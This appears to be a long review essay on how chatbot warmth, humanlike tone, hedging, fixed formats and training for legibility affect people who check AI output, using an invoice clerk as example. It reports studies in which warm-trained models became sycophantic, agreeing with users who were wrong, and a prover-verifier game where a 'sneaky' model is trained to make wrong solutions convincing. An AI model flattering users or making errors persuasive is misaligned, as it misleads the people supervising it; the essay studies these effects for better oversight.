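Both experiments asked people whether they *would* check, which is a poor guide to whether they do. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave participants answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to its sources. Participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but they clicked a link for only about one third. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. One said that if a link's title gave the same answer as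 the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer."

### A warm chatbot and a wrong answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, avoided this problem by tracking what people opened in their browsers. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three and wrong for three. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, press a button to search the web, or use any other source.

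One group saw answers from a neutral chatbot. The other saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a cheerful offer of more help at the end. The table shows the effect of warmth on each outcome. A positive number means the outcome was more common among people with the warm chatbot.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | .030 |
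| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | .077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 0.18 | .225 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | .388 |
| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | .751 |
| Opened an ordinary web page | −0.59 | .502 |

Log-odds are less obscure than they look. If $p$ is a person's chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, and $p'$ is the chance with the warm one, then

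$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.72$$

A warm manner roughly doubles the odds that someone accepts a chatbot's mistake. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's mistake would have a 67% chance of accepting the warm one's, though the data are compatible with anything from 52% to 80%.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, warmth had almost as large an effect when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (0.66 against 0.72). They emphasise that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong, but I don't think the numbers support that distinction. Warmth more likely made people somewhat readier to accept whatever the chatbot said. Even that is tentative, because only one of the eight results in the table passes the usual 5% threshold, though it is on the outcome the researchers had predicted.

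Agreeing more often with the chatbot's wrong answers didn't clearly make people less accurate. One reason is that each question had four options, so some people who accepted a wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong one. Across all six questions, agreeing more also helped people when the chatbot was right.

That second effect could hide a rise in undetected errors from a supervisor. Suppose the AI system is right about 190 of 200 invoices, and that with a neutral tone the clerk accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. The clerk then makes the correct decision on 176 invoices (88%) and lets 5 errors through. If a warm tone had the effects in the table, the clerk would be correct on about 183 invoices (about 92%) but would let nearly 7 errors through, a third more than before.

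Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, which depended mostly on the person. 82 people opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, and 63 never did. Differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that the researchers' other measures left unexplained. But this makes the experiment a weak test of whether warmth reduces checking. If most people always check or never check, asking six questions adds little information beyond asking one, and the experiment is in effect a comparison of two groups of roughly a hundred people. It could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

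In the study by Yazan and colleagues, which tracked what people opened, those who said they trusted chatbots were much less likely to open an ordinary web page. Muir and Moray found the same pattern with the milk plant, but Pyae's survey found no relationship between trust and checking. Tracked behaviour is better evidence of checking than a survey question. Only 8.5% of people in Pyae's survey said they rarely verified anything, whereas 28% of the tracked participants opened no other source, though the two groups used chatbots for different things. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because their checking had turned up mistakes.

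More worryingly for supervision, people were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. Opening a larger number of ordinary web pages didn't make them more accurate either. This is partly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading claims that were common in search results. For example, a quick search for the mirror question could easily turn up the more famous 2006 elephant study instead of the 2001 dolphin study. The clerk's purchase order is a much better check because it normally settles what the company agreed to pay.

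Participants also hardly used the sources that the chatbot supplied. Its links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influences people when sources conflict and they have to choose between them. If so, tone affects how people decide rather than whether they check. The researchers think this influence is subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they judged the answers. This is weak evidence, because the others may have left warmth out because it made no difference to them. Of the seven who mentioned it, four counted it against the chatbot.

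### Steady delivery or human rhythm

Warm wording is only one part of a humanlike manner. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) also varied timing and length, which makes their work more relevant to the choice between natural output and output with a predictable form.

They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes and describe what made it seem human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and 22.5% mentioned the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

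The experiment itself involved another 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers changed two things independently:

- *Delivery.* The humanlike version varied its response time and the length of its messages, used colloquialisms and emojis, and had a human icon and a name, such as Alex. The plain version had a robot icon and answered quickly, steadily and neutrally.
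- *Sociability.* The sociable version showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's personality. The other kept mainly to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale, humanlike delivery alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.20, sociability alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39. They didn't make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent.

To measure trust, the researchers had participants play a game for money. Each participant started with 100 points and could send any number $x$ to the chatbot. The game tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many points $y$ to return, so the participant ended with

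$$(100 - x) + y$$

For example, 40 points sent to the chatbot would become 120. If the chatbot returned 60, the participant would finish with 120 points, but if it returned nothing, the participant would finish with 60. Participants knew the chatbot played to maximise its own points.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the plainest one (d = 0.002, p = .969). Further tests ruled out even a fairly small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find a difference. Trust didn't rise significantly on the survey questions either, including one about whether the chatbot's information was correct. People did send more messages to the humanlike version (d = 0.25), so the change in style did affect their behaviour.

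The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, the humanlike versions increased the trust people reported. In Japan, humanlike delivery without the added sociability reduced reported trust and made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. But each version had only about 100 users per country, too few to detect small effects, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

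The result is evidence against the idea that a humanlike manner makes everyone more trusting, but it is weaker evidence about whether a clerk would check an invoice. The game measures whether people expect a chatbot to share its winnings. In Lee and See's terms, that is mostly trust in the chatbot's purpose, while the clerk has to judge its performance. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, so participants had little to verify. The delivery versions also differed in timing, length, tone, name and icon all at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of steady timing or length.

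### Sounding competent

The lack of any change in perceived competence may explain why trust stayed the same. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied warmth and competence separately. Their 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 interactions with Gemini 2.0. For about half the participants, the chatbot's instructions set its warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, the instructions set its *cognitive* empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and *affective* empathy (sharing the feeling).

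Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of a chatbot's humanlikeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale, but raised trust by only 0.60. Competence raised trust by 2.31 points and had no significant effect on humanlikeness. Cognitive empathy, where the chatbot seems to understand the user's problem, raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy, where it seems to share the user's feelings, made it seem more humanlike but didn't raise trust.

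This supports the earlier worry that a neat table could make the clerk less careful than a friendly paragraph would, if the table looks more competent. Trusting a system that seems competent may be reasonable, since the instructions that made the chatbot sound more capable may also have improved its answers. Kadambi and colleagues collected only ratings, so their results can't show whether people agreed with more errors or checked less.

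Most of the effect of warmth came from the step between minimal and medium warmth. Going from medium to maximal made no significant difference to humanlikeness or trust. If that holds elsewhere, removing the emojis from a very chatty assistant may do little, because the assistant would still be fairly warm. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one, since people rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66.

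### "I'm not sure, but"

Some humanlike phrases, such as "I'm not sure", may make people more careful. Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. The study's AI search engine was right about four and wrong about the other four.

In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a second group, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw AI answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

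| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Found it humanlike (1 to 5) | | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

People who saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", agreed with the AI less and were more accurate than those who saw none. A further analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. Neither kind made the system seem more humanlike, so the first-person hedges didn't work by making people think of it as a person.

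Hedging also affected how often people checked the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, the increase with hedging, from 19% to 27%, wasn't significant.

The benefit of hedging in the first person is less certain than the benefit of hedging at all. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, and a hedge cut agreement more in the impersonal group (from 85% to 71%) than in the first-person group (from 80% to 73%). The clearest difference was that people who saw "I'm not sure" were less keen to use the system. That is sensible when a system is wrong half the time, though a designer might see it as a drawback.

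The gain in accuracy calls for the same caution, because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. When half the answers are wrong, any nudge to look elsewhere is useful. But when errors are rare, hedges don't help a supervisor much unless they appear more often on wrong answers. If the clerk's system gets about 10 of 200 invoices wrong and hedges on a random 100, the clerk will check 100 invoices to find about 5 errors, and the other 5 or so will look more certain by contrast.

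They also have to mean the same thing to everyone. *Relying on the Unreliable*, another study from the same year, compared how people responded to different phrases.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The order of the phrases in between is harder to guess. "I'm pretty sure" led to 52% reliance, "I'm fairly sure" to 68% and "I'm pretty confident" to 84%. A writer who varied these phrases for style would unintentionally change how much people relied on the answer.

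*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that language models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt, because users find this intuitive. Percentages can suggest precision that a system doesn't have, and some readers misinterpret them. But the paper also gives good reasons to be wary of humanlike hedging. Earlier studies found that "possible" can stand for any probability from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, so a listener can't always tell whether a hedge expresses doubt. Of the five commercial models that Ulmer and colleagues examined, some hedged in a way that tracked their errors perfectly, while others worded their wrong answers more confidently than their right ones.

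The invoice assistant's "I think it's fine to go ahead" has this problem, because the clerk can't tell whether "I think" expresses real doubt or is just a friendly way of saying "PAY". A system could sound humanlike and still be predictable if it used "I'm not sure" only for a defined level of doubt, always in the same words and the same place. Kim and colleagues came fairly close, because their hedges always replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of an answer, though the wording varied.

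### From paid volunteers to people who sign off

The participants in these experiments were students or members of online panels who used a system for only minutes, and none had to answer for a mistake at work. A trained clerk might be harder to sway, because the clerk knows what a normal invoice looks like and can check it against the order. But a clerk who has worked with a pleasant assistant for a year and has 60 invoices left at five o'clock might be easier to sway than a volunteer answering six questions. Clinicians who check AI-drafted messages would be a closer match to people who supervise AI at work than these participants were.

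The experiments also compared one conversational style with another, and none compared a chatty paragraph with a fixed table, so they may understate how much a plain format would change people's behaviour. They mostly tested style with the answers held fixed or with little to get wrong. Whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate is a separate question.

Some researchers think the emphasis on risk has gone too far. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanizing Machines* that humanlike cues can make a system easier to use, and that designers should adjust them to suit the system's purpose and competence. The evidence that a humanlike manner doesn't reliably raise trust partly supports this view. But a single setting is too crude for supervision, because the clerk's system may be excellent with ordinary invoices and poor with credit notes, and no one level of humanlikeness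 can match both.

I worry more about how a friendly tone affects the clerk once the order is open than about whether it stops the clerk from opening it. Whether people check seems to depend heavily on habit, and an employer can require a check whatever the output sounds like. It is harder to make a rule for what the clerk should do when the order lists £4,150, the supplier gives £4,310, and the assistant cheerfully replies that it's fine.

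## What happens to accuracy and user preference when a model is made less humanlike?

The experiments on friendly chatbots mostly showed people the same answers and changed only the style, but developers can't count on changing a model's style without also changing its answers. Training the clerk's assistant to drop its greetings, or making it fill in a table, may also change which invoices it gets wrong, and the people who use it may like it less.

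### Which answers people choose

HumT, Cheng and colleagues' measure of humanlike tone, lets researchers study preferences on a large scale without rating each text by hand. If "Hello!" is three times as probable after "he said" or "she said" as after "it said", averaged over 100 runs, its HumT score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The program reads only the first 300 characters, so a long answer's score depends only on its opening.

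Cheng and colleagues scored more than 400,000 examples from five collections of paired answers, each pair with a record of which answer was preferred. (In one collection, UltraFeedback, an AI model made the choices.) The preferred answers were less humanlike on average in all five, but the differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, a collection of choices by about 1,500 people in 75 countries. The rejected answers there scored about 0.08 and the preferred ones about 0.04. The paper's text gives these two numbers the other way round, but that contradicts its own conclusion and is presumably a slip. Because the scores are logarithms, the difference works out as

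$$\frac{e^{0.08} - e^{0.04}}{e^{0.04}} \approx 4\%$$

With this many examples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference, 4%, is more informative than its significance. Greetings were an exception, as the replies people preferred were about 3% *more* humanlike, though this difference wasn't significant. It makes sense that someone who types "hi" would want a reply like "Hi! How can I help you?" Age, gender, race and familiarity with language models made no significant difference to people's preferences.

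The two answers in each of these comparisons usually came from different models, some of which were better than others, so the comparisons don't show that tone was the reason for the choice. In one pair, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected answer began "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one went straight into a list of methods. The user may have chosen that answer because of the list and not minded the other's friendly opening.

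### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues also changed the tone directly, with a training method they call DumT. They picked 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was also the less humanlike one, then used them to train Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, with *direct preference optimization*. This technique makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the rejected one.

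The trained model sounded less human, as intended. It also did better than the original on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two ready-made answers. But so did a comparison model trained on 500 random pairs, without regard to tone, so most of the improvement probably came from learning people's preferences in general. The benchmark also favours a plain tone for reasons unrelated to ability. In one of its sets of maths problems, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that had only learned to avoid "I" would score higher on them.

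Human judges then compared the less humanlike model with the original on 500 prompts where the two models' tone clearly differed. They preferred the less humanlike model on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%. The difference wasn't statistically significant. If people had no real preference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 30% of the time.

The judges' comments are more useful than the score. Those who chose the plainer answers said they were "less wordy" and "more to the point", and some disliked an AI claiming to be sorry. Others chose the original because it was friendly and engaging. The judges were reading answers to general questions one at a time, and a clerk with 200 invoices to read would presumably care more about wordiness.

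### What warmth training did to accuracy

DumT's tests provide little evidence about whether the model got facts right. The best evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment that changed models in the opposite direction, by making them warmer. Warmth isn't the same as humanlike tone, though. The correlation between them was 0.45 in Cheng and colleagues' data, compared with 0.87 between humanlike tone and social closeness.

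Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then *fine-tuned* (further trained) five existing models, ranging in size from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs.

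| What the question contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For scale, 7.4 points would mean about 15 more errors in 200 invoices, though the experiment didn't test anything like invoices.

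The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, 10 to 30 points, which the paper never derives. That range fits some combinations of model and question but not the average, since even the worst condition in the table averages only 12.1 points. Averaged across the tests, the worst losses exceeded 20 points for Qwen-32b but stayed below 10 for GPT-4o. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write "up to 30% less accurate", which makes clear that this is an upper limit but turns percentage points into a percentage. A model that falls from 90% correct to 60% has lost 30 points and is 33% less accurate. The 7.4-point figure summarizes the effect better, since 30 points is roughly the worst case.

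The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

To test whether any fine-tuning would have increased errors in the same way, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style, direct and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included this test for only two models, and the journal version added GPT-4o. The plain style therefore reduced accuracy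 only slightly or not at all, which is the most relevant finding here for anyone who wants to make the clerk's assistant less chatty.

The warm rewriting changed more than tone. The instructions required GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A model trained on such replies may learn to agree with people as well as to sound kind. When the researchers asked the warm version of Mistral-Small who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, it replied, "You're absolutely right, and I appreciate you pointing that out," although they hadn't pointed anything out. The model then named John Swinney, the next leader, instead of Alex Salmond, who had resigned.

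### Was the warmth to blame?

The instructions for the cold control also asked for concise, information-focused answers, which may itself have helped accuracy. A cleaner control would train models on the original replies without rewriting them. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) used this control with 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The table averages the results over the three models.

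| Test | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points even when the tone of the training data was unchanged, and rewriting the data to be warmer did not lower it further. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. Results were better when they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and warm training on these examples left the three scores in the table almost unchanged.

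The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the losses that Ibrahim and colleagues found, because their cold models went through the same process and mostly kept their accuracy. But Shi and colleagues used smaller models and nearly ten times as many conversations. That much training on old ChatGPT replies could make a small model worse regardless of tone, and hide any smaller effect of warmth. The original experiment needs the missing control to show how much of the 7.4 points is due to warmth.

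Shi and colleagues' own results also contain some evidence against warmth. One of their tests, MASK, pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. Even after training on the better-matched examples, the warm models became less honest on this test, falling from 50% to 27% for Llama, 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. Models trained on the same questions with a tone to suit each subject, such as direct for maths and warm for emotional support, scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. The mixed-tone models were also trained on firm replies to users who were wrong, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone either. It does suggest that models shouldn't be trained to reassure everyone about everything.

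There is also some doubt about how to measure warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used a score related to HumT, which compares how well a text fits a speaker such as a friend with how well it fits one such as a stranger. When Shi and colleagues used this score to pick the more empathetic of two answers, it matched people's judgements only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. This weakens Ibrahim and colleagues' findings less than it might, because they also had people confirm that the trained models seemed warmer, and empathy isn't quite the same as warmth.

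Asking a model to be warm has less predictable effects than retraining it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy when they put the instructions in a system prompt, where a developer sets instructions for the model. With similar instructions, Shi and colleagues saw GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fall from 73% to 62%. Llama 3.1 8B's score on school maths rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged it to work through problems, but its score on medical reasoning halved. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open-weight (downloadable) models. The agreeable persona made some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, much more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, but had less effect on others, such as GPT-OSS 20B.

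All of these models are well behind today's best. The journal version of the warmth study appeared in April 2026 but tested the same five models as the 2025 version, and the newer models in the reply are small. The results show that changing a model's manner can alter its accuracy, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a current leading model.

### The cost of a fixed format

The clerk's table often needs a fixed format as well as a plain tone, because other software has to read it too. Developers commonly use JSON, a notation that labels each value with its field name. They can request it in the prompt or enforce it with *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any next piece of text that would break the format.

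In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how a fixed output format affects a model's reasoning. They gave several models the same school maths problems and asked for the working and the answer in either ordinary text or JSON with set fields. They varied the wording of the prompts and averaged the results.

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON with set fields |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% |
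| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% |

The worst result is partly misleading. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to these problems had errors that stopped software from reading them, so it may have been failing at JSON more than at maths. But GPT-3.5 Turbo still lost 27 points, even though its answers were almost always readable.

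One cause was the order of the fields. In another task, the models had to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning. A language model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning after the answer can't help it find the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo got fewer than 2% right in JSON mode, compared with 57% in ordinary text.

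The clerk wants the verdict at the top, where it is easy to find, but the model has to write it last. Software can solve this by moving the last field to the first line for display. Tam and colleagues also tried letting models answer in ordinary text and then convert the answer to the required format. This kept nearly all the accuracy of free text, with only occasional conversion mistakes.

Strict formats helped with some tasks. When choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 42% of the time in ordinary text, 60% when asked for JSON and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format kept the model to the permitted answers. Choosing between "PAY" and "HOLD" is like choosing a diagnosis, but an invoice system also has to reason about whether a complicated discount explains £160.

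Later studies mostly don't attribute the loss in accuracy to enforcing the format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that if the prompt already asks for the format, enforcing it only removes answers that would have been invalid anyway. In its tests, enforced output consistently beat unenforced output when the prompts and formats matched, though reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning in free text. *The Format Tax* (2026), which covers ten models and four formats, likewise found that most of the loss came from simply asking for a format. Examples and explanations of the format didn't close the gap, but letting the model reason first and format afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

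The size of the loss also depends on the model. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), answering in JSON lowered accuracy by 36 points for a Claude Haiku model, 28 for GPT-4o-mini and 12 for GPT-4o. XML, a different notation, lowered it about as much, so JSON's brackets and quotation marks weren't the cause. GPT-4o-mini did worst when it had to reply by filling in the inputs to a software command. It did this without any visible reasoning, and its accuracy on hard maths problems fell to 10%. *The Format Tax* found that most open-weight models lost accuracy, but recent closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, lost almost none.

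The most worrying failure for a supervisor is one that *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes in small models as "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema is the list of fields and the kinds of value they may hold. Unreadable output is an obvious error, but a wrong recommendation in a properly completed form looks like a correct one, and enforcing the format makes every error look this way.

### Training answers to be easy to check

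A tidy answer can still be hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI using school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if people can tell whether it is correct, whereas Dragan uses the word for motion that reveals a robot's goal.

The researchers first trained a model with a reward only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most. The model had started from human-written mathematics, and its solutions became harder to check as they moved away from that style,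 so making output less humanlike doesn't automatically help the person who checks it.

To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how likely each one is to be correct. Training repeats three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
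3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the training data for the next verifier.

The ideal outcome has two parts. Write $c(x,z)$ for whether solution $z$ to problem $x$ is correct (1 or 0), $v(x,z)$ for the verifier's score from 0 to 1, and $h(x)$ for the helpful prover's solution. Then

$$\text{completeness:}\quad c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{soundness:}\quad c(x,z) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,z) = 0$$

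The helpful prover always gives a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and no prover of the same kind can convince the verifier with a wrong one. The second condition, soundness, distinguishes this from training a model only to be persuasive, since such a model could convince the verifier with a confident wrong answer.

Although no person took part in the game, the solutions that suited a small model also suited people. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the model's solutions before training, and were correct much more often. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

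The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't do the task at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

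The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This could leave the clerk worse off, since solutions that are easier to check don't help much if there are twice as many errors to find.

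Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They train one, the solver, only to get the right answer. The other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. In their test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. They suggest that this version may also have scored lower because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. If so, part of the lost accuracy has the same cause as the losses with JSON.

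A translator could be dangerous if it made the solver's mistakes more convincing. Kim and Lee's training is meant to prevent this by rewarding an especially convincing explanation when the solver is right and penalising one when the solver is wrong. But they didn't test the results on people, so nobody knows whether a person would find the mistakes easier to spot. They also used small, old models. Both studies needed problems with known answers, which an accounts department might get from settled invoices.

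### Which costs come from tone, format and training

None of these experiments clearly showed that a plain tone itself does harm. Readers liked the less humanlike answers about as well, and training models to be cold left their accuracy roughly unchanged. If tone is harmful, warmth is the more likely source, and more because the model agrees with people who are wrong than because its wording is friendly. An assistant that says "Hi!" and then firmly points out the missing £160 may be no less accurate than a blunt one.

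Requiring a fixed format lowers accuracy mostly because it keeps the model from reasoning before it answers, so a developer can usually avoid the loss by having the model work out the problem first and then fill in the form. The loss is largest in weak models and nearly disappears in recent closed ones.

The drawbacks of training are the hardest to predict. Fine-tuning on unsuitable data can make a model less accurate even if its style stays the same, and rewarding only correct answers can make its work harder to check. Retraining a model to change its style could also shift its errors to cases the clerk has learned not to check, as the updates did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

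## When does predictable output make supervision worse?

Predictable output saves effort because people learn what they can skip. By the two-hundredth invoice, the clerk skips the supplier's name and the table labels and goes straight to the fifth line. This works until something important appears in a part the clerk has learned to skip, or in a kind of output the clerk has learned to approve.

### Steady automation and missed failures

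Automation with constant reliability can make its supervisor less attentive. The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which used a simple flight simulator to compare automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail.

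Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on one screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and backed up a program that monitored four gauges. A pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge sixteen times every ten minutes. If the program detected the drift, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault. If it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

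For one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half the group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, the number it caught alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The program missed an average of 4.5 faults a block in both groups, so only the pattern differed. Everyone knew the program was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

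After four blocks, people with the varying program were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. The rate stayed low for people with the steady program, and the gap was significant in every block but the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off. The steady group then improved but still did worse than the other group.

Parasuraman and his colleagues drew their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter reinforces that attitude. If a program keeps changing, the attitude never becomes fixed.

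People whose steady program missed 7 faults in 16 were no more alert than people whose steady program missed 2. That comparison is weak, because it involved only six people on each side if the groups were equal in size, and the better program left each person only two faults to catch per block. Later work suggests that the level of reliability does matter. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people who weren't pilots on a similar simulator with low, moderate and high reliability, and found more complacency when reliability was steadily high. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, cites several studies that agree, and adds that the risk is greater when nobody explains how the aid behaves. These studies support the general link between dependable machines and poor monitoring more strongly than the original contrast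 between steady and varying reliability.

In the simulator, a green light marked "OK" stayed on above the gauges whenever the program detected no fault, including when it had missed one. People could easily take the light to mean that the gauges were fine, when it meant only that the program hadn't found a problem. An invoice table that shows "PAY" in the usual place has the same ambiguity.

A less steady system can keep the clerk more alert and still let more wrong payments through. Suppose a steady system makes 10 errors in 200 invoices and a drowsy clerk catches half of them, so 5 wrong payments go out. Another system, whose accuracy varies from day to day, makes 30 errors in 200. The clerk stays alert enough to catch 80% of them, but 6 wrong payments still go out, and the clerk has worked much harder.

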